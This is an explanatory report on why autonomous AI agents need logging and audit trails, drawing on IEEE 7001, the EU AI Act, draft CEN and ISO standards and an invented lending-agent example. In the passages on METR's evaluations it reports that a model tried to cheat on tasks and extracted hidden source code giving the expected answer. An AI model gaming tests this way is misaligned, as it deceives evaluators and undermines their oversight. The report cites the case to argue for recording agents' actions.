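# Transparency as an engineering requirement for autonomous systems

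## What transparency means for a system that acts on its own

Engineers of autonomous systems use "transparency" to mean honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form its recipients can use. Developers provide it through documentation, records that the system makes automatically while it runs, and explanations and reports that people later draw from those records. Ethical guidelines from many countries and European Union law call for transparency, but most of these texts do not specify what a developer has to build or how an outsider could check that it works.

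Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, give three reasons for wanting transparency. Autonomous systems go wrong, and transparency is necessary to discover how and why. Users need to understand the systems they deal with. And without adequate transparency, nobody can hold anyone to account. The paper describes the draft of IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that also writes technical standards. Winfield and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to write a standard on transparency. They warn that a system is transparent only if its designers make it so, which can be very difficult for some systems, such as neural networks and programs that go on learning in use.

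### Autonomous systems and agents

The draft standard defines an autonomous system as one that can make its own decisions in response to data or another stimulus, with varying degrees of human intervention. This includes driverless cars, drones and care robots, as well as software such as chatbots, medical diagnosis programs and systems that recommend loans. A system is therefore more autonomous the more it decides and acts without a person approving each step.

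One way to grade autonomy is by how much the human user still has to do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, uses a scale on which the user is an operator at the lowest level, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and, at the highest level, an observer. A single product can cover much of the scale. Ordinary chat is at the lowest level, while a "deep research" mode in the same window may run at the third level or above. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concludes that autonomy is a property of a deployment rather than of a model, because it depends on the model's behaviour, the product's design and the user's supervision habits. Deciding how much transparency a system needs therefore requires looking at more than the model.

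An agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools. A tool call is one request by the agent to another program, such as a database query, a payment or an email. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent and uses a simple one, an AI system with tools that let it act. Staufer and colleagues use stricter criteria. To enter their index, a product had to make at least three tool calls reliably without step-by-step instructions, change things in its environment rather than only converse, and handle loosely worded tasks. Both accounts centre on tool calls, which makes record-keeping easier. Each call is a distinct moment when the agent interacts with something outside itself, and ordinary software can record it even when nobody can explain what happened inside the model.

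### An invented example: the lending agent

Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle the 2,000 loan applications it receives each day. For each one, the agent queries a credit bureau (a company that keeps records of people's borrowing), has a second agent check documents such as payslips, and decides on its own whether to approve the loan if the amount is under a set limit. It then writes to the applicant.

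Each application produces about 40 events, so the bank has 80,000 events a day, almost one every second. An event is a change of state that may be worth recording, or an expected change that did not happen. The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard that the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) released for comment in May 2026, explicitly includes expected changes that did not happen. For example, if the credit bureau never replies and the lending agent decides the loan anyway, the missing reply may be the most important fact about the case.

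The log is the time-stamped record of events that the system produces automatically. An audit trail consists of log entries that are linked and protected so that someone else can reconstruct and verify a course of action. The lending agent's log might hold one entry for the bureau's reply, another for the second agent's finding on a payslip and a third for the letter to the applicant, scattered among thousands of others from the same hour. These three entries become an audit trail when an outsider can tell that they concern the same application and can detect any later changes to them.

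The European Union's 2024 AI Act distinguishes the provider of such a system from its deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, the provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it under its own authority in its work. If a bank buys its lending agent from a software firm, the bank is the deployer and the firm is the provider. A bank that builds the agent for itself and runs it under its own name is both. When the provider and deployer are different companies, knowledge about the system is divided between them. Staufer and colleagues observe that when a business builds an agent on another company's platform, the platform company cannot anticipate every use, and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

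### The definition in IEEE 7001

The draft of IEEE 7001 defines transparency as the transfer of information from an autonomous system, or from its designers, to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of detail that are meaningful to the recipient. The definition is useful because each part rules something out. Winfield and colleagues call it workable but do not claim it is universal, and they doubt that any ethical value can have a universal definition.

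The honesty condition excludes false and deceptive information. If the lending agent rejected an applicant because it could not read a payslip, a letter citing a low credit score fails this condition, however clearly it is written. The condition about causes also excludes much true information. The bank could publish the agent's average accuracy, the name of its model and a list of its suppliers without telling any applicant why the agent rejected them.

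The condition about form means that transparency to one person may be useless to another. Forty log entries could be just what an engineer needs to find a fault, but they would not help the applicant. The standard therefore treats five groups separately: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. It grades transparency for each group on its own scale, and a system that does well for one group may do badly for the rest. The mention of designers matters because some causes lie in choices people made long before the system ran, so records of those choices count too.

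The terms traceability and explainability are often used in place of transparency. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was functioning. In the sense that CEN takes from the AI Act, the logs must allow a reconstruction good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. Explainability, for Winfield and colleagues, is the part of transparency that people without expertise can follow. Legal usage is looser than either definition. *Transparency Obligations*, a commentary written while the AI Act was still a draft, quotes a recital that includes traceability and explainability in transparency, along with several duties to inform, such as making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system.

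A system can have traceability without explainability, or the reverse. With a complete log, the bank's engineers could reconstruct every query and reply in one day's 2,000 applications and still have nothing that an applicant would understand. An agent might also produce a fluent, courteous explanation with no record behind it. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc et al., 2023) objects to such explanations in a critique of the AI Act as first proposed. It argues that when explanations replace transparency, the provider decides what outsiders see, and outsiders cannot check whether the account is accurate.

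The people drafting IEEE 7001 argued over a version of the same problem, which was whether a log is enough or someone must put it in context. Context makes a log intelligible, but a system that supplies it is interpreting its own conduct and may introduce errors or bias. Winfield and colleagues also cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. These problems don't justify withholding explanations from applicants, but they are a reason to build the record first, so that someone else can check the explanations against it.

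### From accident recorders to software agents

The engineering side begins in aviation. Airliners carry flight data recorders, the "black boxes" from which investigators learn why an accident happened, and Winfield and colleagues consider an equivalent essential for autonomous systems. Driverless cars had only simpler recorders, and according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, their data showed what went wrong but not why. The ethical side began with a worry about deception. In September 2010 a group at a retreat of two British research councils drew up five rules for robotics, which Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) later published formally in *Principles of Robotics*. Under the fourth, a robot's machine nature should be transparent, so that nobody can use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users. Under the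 fifth, it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot, perhaps through a register like the one for cars.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, 88% of them issued after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, more than any other principle. IEEE began an ethics initiative in 2016 that led to the standard IEEE 7001-2021. The AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to make logging possible. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, this duty applies to some of those systems from December 2027 and to others from August 2028.

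According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the public could use language models only as chatbots a couple of years ago, whereas the company's products now run code, manage files and carry out tasks across several applications. Record-keeping has kept pace in some agents but not in others. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, 10 provided detailed traces of their actions and showed their reasoning, while 12 offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. The survey used public information and no experimental tests, so some products may record more than their makers disclose, though undisclosed records are of little help to outsiders who want to check.

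### Principle, duty and requirement

The principle "be transparent" expresses a value that hardly anyone disputes, partly because it doesn't commit anyone to anything specific. Jobin and colleagues reached their total of 73 documents by counting explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure as transparency, and the documents differed widely on what an organisation should disclose. Some named source code, while others named the use of data, the system's limitations, the responsible party or investments in AI. Two banks with opposite disclosure practices could therefore both sincerely claim to follow the principle.

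The legal duty under the AI Act is narrower. High-risk AI systems, the class with the heavier obligations, must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. A lending agent in that class that had no means of logging would clearly be in breach, but most cases will be less clear. The Act requires traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and an inspector cannot tell from that wording alone whether one log line per loan is enough.

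An engineering requirement is specific enough to test, such as "The system records every payment call, with its result, within one second." A tester could have an agent make 500 payments in a trial environment, then compare the payment system's own list of them with the agent's log. The agent fails if any entry is missing, lacks a result, or was recorded more than one second after the call. Two testers working independently should reach the same verdict, which the principle and the duty can't guarantee as they stand.

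The law does not specify those details. Somebody had to choose payment calls as the events to log, the result as the content and one second as the permissible delay, and any of those choices could be wrong for the purpose. An agent could also pass the test while its log held nothing about why it made the payments. A testable requirement can therefore be insufficient, and a system will need many requirements, each traceable to something that a particular group has to find out.

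Transparency can be written as a testable requirement, though some doubt this because it is not a physical quantity like energy consumption. The group drafting IEEE 7001 faced the same difficulty, and Winfield and colleagues describe the solution. What an accident investigator can discover about the events before an accident ranges from nothing to a detailed timeline, and one can set thresholds within that range that a system demonstrably meets or does not. The standard sets such thresholds in general terms and lets designers decide how to meet them. The designers of the lending agent might require that, before any refusal letter goes out, the log contain the bureau's reply or a note that none arrived, the result of the document check, and the grounds for the agent's decision. An auditor could then check the logs for 200 randomly chosen refusals.

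## Why more autonomy calls for more recording

When a loan officer decides an application, the bank can later draw on what the officer remembers, any notes the officer kept, and, if the case was difficult, probably a colleague who discussed it. When the lending agent decides the same application alone, the bank has only the log and whatever traces the agent left in other systems. More autonomy tends to call for more recording because people witness fewer steps, chains of action grow longer, actions take effect outside the system, agents delegate to other agents, and there are more actions than anyone can watch. Some of these factors depend on autonomy much more than others.

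### Steps without a witness

Someone who follows an agent's work can later tell an investigator what happened. Among tool calls that other companies' software made using Claude models through Anthropic's API, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of those on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on highly complex ones. People are therefore less often involved in complex tasks, where there is more to explain. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

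Losing the human approver as a witness matters less if that person was paying little attention. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) warns that disengaged users may approve actions without much care. A clerk who approved 300 payments in an afternoon can't say much about the 212th. The credit bureau also has a record of the agent's query, and the bank's mail system has a copy of the letter. These show that the agent acted, but only its own log can show what information it had at the time.

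### Longer chains of action

If each step an agent takes has an independent 0.1% chance of a consequential error, the chance of at least one such error in *n* steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 3.9% for a run of 40 steps and 63% for a run of 1,000. If each of the lending agent's 40 events per application counts as a step, about 78 of the day's 2,000 applications would contain an error.

Real steps are rarely independent. An agent works in a loop of observing, reasoning and acting. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues note in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) that errors can accumulate from one round to the next. A lending agent that misreads a payslip at step 5 may use the wrong income in every later step. Dependence can also make the sum too pessimistic, because errors that all come from one unusual payslip format cluster in a few applications and leave the rest clean.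 The bank would therefore have to measure its own error rate, which requires a log.

A faulty step is also harder to find in a longer run. If the bank keeps only the final result of a 1,000-step run, the error could have come from any step. If the bank also logs the agent's working state after each step, and errors stay visible in later states, an investigator can check the state at the midpoint to learn which half of the run contains the faulty step, then repeat the process on that half. This finds the step in about ten checks.

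*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls logging "especially critical" for agents. It argues that an agent's audit trail must make it possible to reconstruct a long chain of decisions and actions, whereas a simpler system's records need only cover the model's output.

### Actions that nobody can undo

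A text-only system that misunderstands a request returns a poor answer, which the user can ignore. An agent that misunderstands the same request can delete data, change records or send messages with the user's own privileges, as *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) points out in its study of a popular open-source agent. If an agent overwrites a customer's address, the old one may survive only in the log, so the log needs to record the value both before and after the change.

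In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic judged only 0.8% of actions irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls. Its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. The lending agent takes a similar action at the end of every application, so at least 2,000 of its 80,000 daily events, or 2.5%, are of this kind.

This mechanism depends more on the agent's permissions than on its autonomy. An agent that asks before every deletion can still delete the wrong file if the person approving makes a mistake. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that runs unattended with only a calculator has high autonomy but very little agency, and it would need hardly any logging. Autonomy makes irreversible actions more dangerous by removing the last chance to stop a mistake before it takes effect. The bank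 then learns of the mistake from its consequences and has to work backwards to find the cause.

### Delegation to other agents

The lending agent sends a payslip to a second agent and receives the answer "income confirmed". If that answer is wrong, the lending agent's log shows only that the agent relied on it. To find the fault, an investigator also needs the second agent's record and a link between that record and the original request. Bengio and colleagues warn that when several agents are involved, it can be especially unclear which one acted or on whose authority. They make whoever operates the coordinating software responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent.

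A bank that delegates work to a clerk can usually interview the clerk about it later. But coordinating software increasingly creates agents for a single task and destroys them soon afterwards, so nobody can question them or run them again in the same state. Al-Refai and colleagues observe that a minor error in one agent's output spreads as other agents use it.

Delegation can also make human oversight look greater than it is. Feng and colleagues count whoever issues a request to an agent as its user, and that may be another agent. A log entry reading "approved by user" could therefore describe an action that no person saw. The log has to identify the approver and record whether it was a person.

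### More events than people can check

If a person needs 30 seconds to check one event, checking the lending agent's 80,000 daily events takes about 667 hours, a full eight-hour day for more than 83 people. One employee could check one event in a hundred in under seven hours, but at an error rate of 0.1%, that sample would contain on average fewer than one of the day's 80 errors. With a log, the bank still has to do the checking, but it can do it later and selectively, by going back to the application a customer complained about or by searching all the entries with software.

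Anthropic has met a similar limit in its own work. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck there.

Agents need more recording than conventional software because their behaviour is harder to predict. Volume alone doesn't explain the need, since payment systems handled more transactions than anyone could watch long before agents existed. Conventional software follows rules that its developers wrote, so a tester who knows the rules can infer a great deal about transactions nobody looked at. A law-firm bulletin on the legal news site Mondaq, summarising guidance from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, contrasts such software with generative AI, whose behaviour nobody can fully specify or anticipate before deployment. A bank can explain a rule-based credit decision by producing the scoring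 rule in force that day, but to explain an agent's decision it needs a record of the individual case.

### What each arrangement has to record

IOSCO's guidance, as the Mondaq bulletin reports it, distinguishes four levels of human involvement. They correspond to systems that advise, act on approval, act unless stopped, and act alone. IOSCO does not list records for these levels, so those in the last column below are inferred from what an investigator would otherwise lack.

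| Arrangement | IOSCO's term | What the person does | Record it makes necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Human-in-control | Uses or ignores the advice | The advice, the information behind it, the system's version and the person's decision |
| Acts on approval | Human-in-the-loop | Approves each action before it happens | The proposal as the approver saw it, who approved it and when, and whether the action matched it |
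| Acts unless stopped | Human-on-the-loop | May object | The notice, the time allowed for objecting, who received it, and any attempt to stop the action and its effect |
| Acts alone | Human-out-of-the-loop | Takes no part | The inputs, every tool call with its result, the limits in force and the state before each change |

These recording requirements are minimums, because even an agent that needs approval to act may make dozens of tool calls before it proposes anything. Recording when each approval happens is easy and useful. If an officer approved 200 loans in ten minutes, the bank can see that each got an average of three seconds, too little time to review a loan.

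When a system acts unless its supervisor objects, silence is hard to interpret. The supervisor may have agreed, been away from the desk, or never received the notice. A log of the action alone doesn't show which of these happened, so the bank has to record that the notice arrived and that the period for objecting ended without a response.

One system can use several arrangements. The lending agent might on its own decide loans under the set limit and send larger ones to an officer for approval. Its log must show which arrangement applied to each application and what the limit was that day. IOSCO planned to examine firms' recordkeeping practices next, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

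### A scale of agent autonomy

The five-level scale that Staufer and colleagues applied to commercial agents comes from Feng and colleagues, who spell out what the user can still do at each level:

1. An operator does the planning, and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over any of the agent's tasks.
3. A consultant can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take direct control.
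4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action.
5. An observer can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

At the fifth level of autonomy, the log is the user's only view of what the agent is doing. Feng and colleagues illustrate the scale with one research request, changing only the user's role and keeping the model and tools the same, to show that developers can choose the level. They also propose measuring the level by having a tester run the agent without help, then add user involvement round by round until the agent succeeds. The tester works out the level from a record of what the user had to do. A deployer who wants to know how autonomous an agent is in practice likewise needs to log human actions as well as the agent's.

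The best-known comparable scale is SAE J3016, which grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when asked. At level 4 the driver doesn't need to take over within those conditions, and at level 5 the car can drive in all conditions that a human driver could. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes a similar scale for agents generally, in which a level 3 agent can decide when to return control to a person.

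Levels of driving automation depend on the conditions in which the automation works. A crash investigator therefore needs to know which mode was active, whether the car was within its permitted conditions and whether it had asked the driver to take over. The scale from Feng and colleagues applies to any task and does not depend on conditions, so the unattended calculator could rank at the top. Neither scale measures how much harm a system could do.

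A logging requirement that applies "from level 3" has to name its scale, because the same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of published criteria, includes a scale on which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. Feng and colleagues use these roles for the user instead, who is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3.

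### Evidence that autonomy is growing

The most cited evidence concerns what agents can do alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a set of tasks and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time the humans needed. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR result of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon.

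METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 16-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty for people, not how long an agent works unattended, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks are mostly software work with clear criteria for success. METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in mid-2026. METR (2026) also found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. The model tried to cheat more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software.

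In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that capabilities are still rising fast but are getting harder to measure. Models did worse where success was a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. The critics have a good case against using METR's time horizon to forecast performance in ordinary jobs, but their evidence is about how far and how fast agents have advanced and does not suggest that runs are getting shorter.

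How much autonomy people actually grant matters more for recording. Anthropic measured this in Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile stretch of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then declined somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was therefore concentrated in a small number of very long runs, which are the hardest to reconstruct from memory.

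Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that they had switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. The figures come from one company and mostly from programming, where results are easy to test. Use is also spreading. According to a later Anthropic analysis, the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, where many developers keep their code, more than doubled after late 2025.

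### Whether risk should set the requirement instead

One view is that the amount of recording should depend on risk rather than autonomy. A program that plays chess against itself a million times involves no human, yet it needs very little recording. A medical system that only suggests doses to a doctor has low autonomy but needs a detailed record, because a wrong dose can kill.

Usage data support the objection. Anthropic had a model score groups of tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are rough comparisons, but anyone who allocated logging by autonomy alone would record the system checks in detail and record too little about the retrieval of medical records, which is riskier. The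 AI Act and IEEE 7001 avoid this mistake. The Act's high-risk class depends largely on a system's intended use, and IEEE 7001 bases the required level of transparency on the system's application and the harm it could cause.

Autonomy removes other sources of evidence, so it increases the need for a log at any given level of risk. If a bank officer wrongly refuses one applicant a €5,000 loan and the bank's autonomous lending agent wrongly refuses another the same loan, the harm is equal. The bank can ask the officer for an explanation, but it has to rely on the log to find out why the agent refused. An assessment of how likely and how severe a harm is does not cover how much anyone could find out afterwards.

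Defenders of the risk approach can answer that a good risk assessment already includes autonomy. The IOSCO guidance on Mondaq has supervisors consider a system's complexity, its human oversight and the severity of possible harm together. It counts oversight because a person might catch a failure in time. This reasoning leaves out that an officer who failed to notice a mistake can still help to explain it, and that this help is lost when the system runs without an officer.

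Risk classification also happens before the system runs, on the assumption that the system will keep to its purpose. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer to one of them. METR could detect such behaviour because it had records of the runs. An agent with access to tools should therefore have at least a basic log of its tool calls, even when its official purpose is harmless, so that someone can discover when the classification no longer fits. This reason for logging doesn't apply to the chess program, which can only move pieces.

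When nothing bad can follow from a decision, missing evidence about it does no harm, however autonomous the system. How much people need to be able to find out about a decision should therefore depend on its risk, and how much of that the log has to supply should depend on the system's autonomy. Frameworks written for agents already combine the two. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies that build their own agents, includes the five autonomy levels in its risk tiers, and Bengio and colleagues want release criteria to reflect autonomy, the sensitivity of the field and the agent's capabilities. If the bank raises the limit under which its lending agent decides alone from €5,000 to €10,000, the loans in between are the same size as before, but their logs need more detail because no officer will have seen them.

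## What the law and the draft standards require of logs

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, such as a bank's lending agent, but it states the requirement in a few general sentences. Standards bodies are drafting two texts to supply the detail.

### Which systems the duty covers

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two ways a system can become high-risk. It can be a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or its purpose can appear in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Credit scoring is on that list, so the lending agent is high-risk.

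The Act does not mention AI agents by name, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out, but its definition of an AI system includes them because it covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The Act classifies systems by what their providers intend them for, so the same agent software can be high-risk in a bank's loan department and fall outside Article 12 when it books meeting rooms.

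In May 2026 the European Commission issued draft guidelines on this classification. According to the summary in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement does not remove a system from the high-risk class, because it does not change the system's purpose. The bank therefore could not avoid the logging duty by having an officer approve every loan. The guidelines also treat several systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and extend this to agents that coordinate linked actions. The lending agent and the second agent that checks payslips would count as one system.

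Systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision are exempt. Help Net Security considers this exemption hard to claim for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results, and it would clearly not cover an agent that decides smaller loans on its own.

Because the law classifies systems by purpose, many agents are not subject to a logging requirement. An agent that manages files for a software company could delete a customer's database, but Article 12 does not apply to it if its purpose is not listed in Annex III and it has no safety role in a regulated product. The developer of a general-purpose model has separate obligations, and the model is not itself classified as high-risk. But a firm that builds such a model into a lending system takes on the duties of a high-risk provider.

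Many robots and vehicles will get their logging rules from laws other than the AI Act. For cars, aircraft and trains, the Act relies mainly on sector legislation to introduce AI requirements, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains. A 2026 amendment moved machinery, including many industrial robots, into the same group. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write the Act's high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

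### When the duty begins

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the text of the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), late standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus left the core requirements unchanged.

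The rules apply to systems already in service on the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that started using its lending agent in mid-2027 could therefore run it for some time without meeting Article 12. That period is hard to predict because providers often replace an agent's underlying model, and people may well disagree about whether a new model is a significant change in design.

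### What Articles 12 and 13 require

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically over its lifetime, so a log that staff fill in by hand does not qualify. Help Net Security takes "lifetime" to run from deployment to decommissioning. CEN's draft logging standard starts the life cycle at inception and includes events from development and field tests. On that reading, records of a trial run on old loan applications would also belong in the log.

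The duty in Article 12 concerns what the system can do. Other articles oblige providers and deployers to keep the resulting logs, for at least six months. The European Commission's text of Article 12 gives three purposes that the recorded events must serve:

1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
2. helping the provider monitor the system after it is on the market
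3. helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

In CEN's draft, "risk" covers only risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these. The Act covers the risk that the lending agent refuses people from one ethnic group more often than other people with the same finances, but not the risk that the bank loses money on loans that borrowers never repay. A log designed for the bank's commercial needs could record every repayment and still not help anyone discover the discrimination.

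A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its first compliance assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Suppose a software firm sold the agent for small consumer loans and the bank began sending it mortgage applications. A log would reveal this change if it included the type and amount of each loan, but not if it held only approvals and refusals.

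The two kinds of monitoring need different information. The software firm would want to compare the agent's performance across several months and banks, for example by how often loan officers overturn its decisions. The bank needs to notice the same morning if the credit bureau stops replying.

Article 13 requires the provider to document how deployers can collect and interpret the logs. Help Net Security compares this documentation to a technical integration guide. If an entry reads "document check: 2", the instructions must explain whether the 2 means that the second agent could not read the payslip or that it suspected a forgery. Without such instructions, the bank might have a complete log and still be unable to use it to monitor the system.

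### What the Act leaves open

The Act doesn't prescribe a log format or a list of fields for most high-risk systems. The provider of the lending agent has to decide whether to record every tool call or only the final decision, and whether to include the model's version and the instructions it received. If its logs don't comply, the provider risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

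The exception is remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. For these systems, Article 12 sets a minimum:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the reference database against which the system checked its input
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the results

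An inspector can check a log for each of these items. The Act has no similar list for credit decisions, but one might include the time of each application, the credit report the agent used, the documents each refusal was based on and the name of any officer who reviewed the refusal.

Even the biometric minimum omits the similarity score at which the system declares a match, and it covers input data only when a search produces a match. If the system misses a wanted person, the minimum log contains no image to show why. This omission spares passers-by from having their faces stored, but an investigator who wanted to know how often the system missed people would need other evidence.

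Article 12 also does not explicitly require logs to be tamper-evident. A Help Net Security article, whose writer is developing a tool that signs log entries, argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could alter it unnoticed. That claim is too strong, because an unprotected log can still be persuasive if it agrees with the records of the credit bureau, which the bank does not control. The concern is reasonable, though, because many of the agent's internal steps leave no outside record to compare. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a draft standard for machinery explicitly requires protected tracing logs and measures against tampering.

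### How a standard can supply the detail

A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into technical specifications. European standards organisations write it at the European Commission's request, and the Commission then checks it against the law. If the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, systems that comply with it gain a "presumption of conformity". The Commission says that public authorities then carry the burden of proving that such a system does not conform. Logging is one of ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards under the AI Act.

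ISO/IEC 24970, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes logging for AI systems in general. The European text, CEN's draft prEN 18229-1, ties logging to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, traces this arrangement to a 1991 agreement under which ISO takes the lead where technical experts already agree, and CEN works alongside or builds on the result. CEN's draft incorporates the ISO/IEC text by reference, which makes some or all of that text compulsory for anyone claiming to follow the European standard.

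### Triggers, information and access in ISO/IEC 24970

The version of ISO/IEC 24970 that went to a vote in November 2025 makes risk the main basis for deciding what to log. The developer has to consider risk when choosing which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which of the relevant ones to log. The lending agent might detect every slow reply from the credit bureau but log a delay only if the agent decided the loan without the reply.

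The draft groups the triggers for logging under three headings:

| Source of the trigger | Examples in the draft | Possible case for the lending agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes | An application arrives with a payslip in an unfamiliar format |
| Automated monitoring | Unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift | Monitoring software finds that refusals in one district have doubled |
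| Human oversight | Interventions by people | A loan officer overturns a refusal |

Model drift is a decline in a model's performance as the data it receives change. None of the draft's trigger headings refers specifically to tool calls or delegation between agents. However, the draft lists communication between a system and its components, and the use of external data, among the possible sources of information to log, and it mentions decisions that one AI system hands to another. A query to the credit bureau clearly fits these descriptions. An agent's provider would have to work out how they apply to a payment, or to a subtask the agent gives to another agent.

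VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes the log contents specified in the draft. For an error, the log records the code, message, severity and impact, followed by any retries, fallback, user notification, escalation and recovery. If the bureau's server failed, the bank could see that the agent tried three times, fell back on last month's credit report and did not notify anyone. The log also includes timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

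This emphasis on errors suits conventional software better than agents. A server that fails produces an error message, but a language model that misreads a payslip usually continues without reporting a problem. Catching such mistakes requires a log of the income the agent used and the document it came from, even when the system reports no error.

The draft also leaves considerable room for choice. It requires logging functions to make it possible to trace connections between events, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. The clause on traceability recommends that entries carry timestamps and, where feasible, appear in the order in which the events happened. The draft includes a sample data structure but imposes no fixed schema. Two lending agents could therefore both follow the standard yet produce logs that the same software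 could not read.

Its documentation requirements may help an inspector more. Where applicable, the developer has to explain and justify the criteria for selecting events, the precision of the timestamps and any limits on storage, and specify what happens when the log is full. An inspector who cannot tell whether a log is "appropriate" can at least examine the developer's reasons. Some of these claims are also easy to test. If the developer states that the agent stops deciding loans when the log is full, a tester can fill the log and submit an application to check.

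VDE reports that governance schemes determine who may read, write or delete logs. In the draft, "governance schemes" means officially adopted rules, which may come from a regulation, a standard, a guideline or another source. Outsiders may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and eventual deletion.

### Traceability and possible harm in prEN 18229-1

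CEN's draft requires the provider to decide how much traceability is appropriate to the system's intended purpose. It defines traceability mainly as the ability to check whether the system ran as the version sold and within that purpose. For the lending agent, this would mean being able to check which version handled an application, what settings applied and whether the agent was sold to assess that kind of loan.

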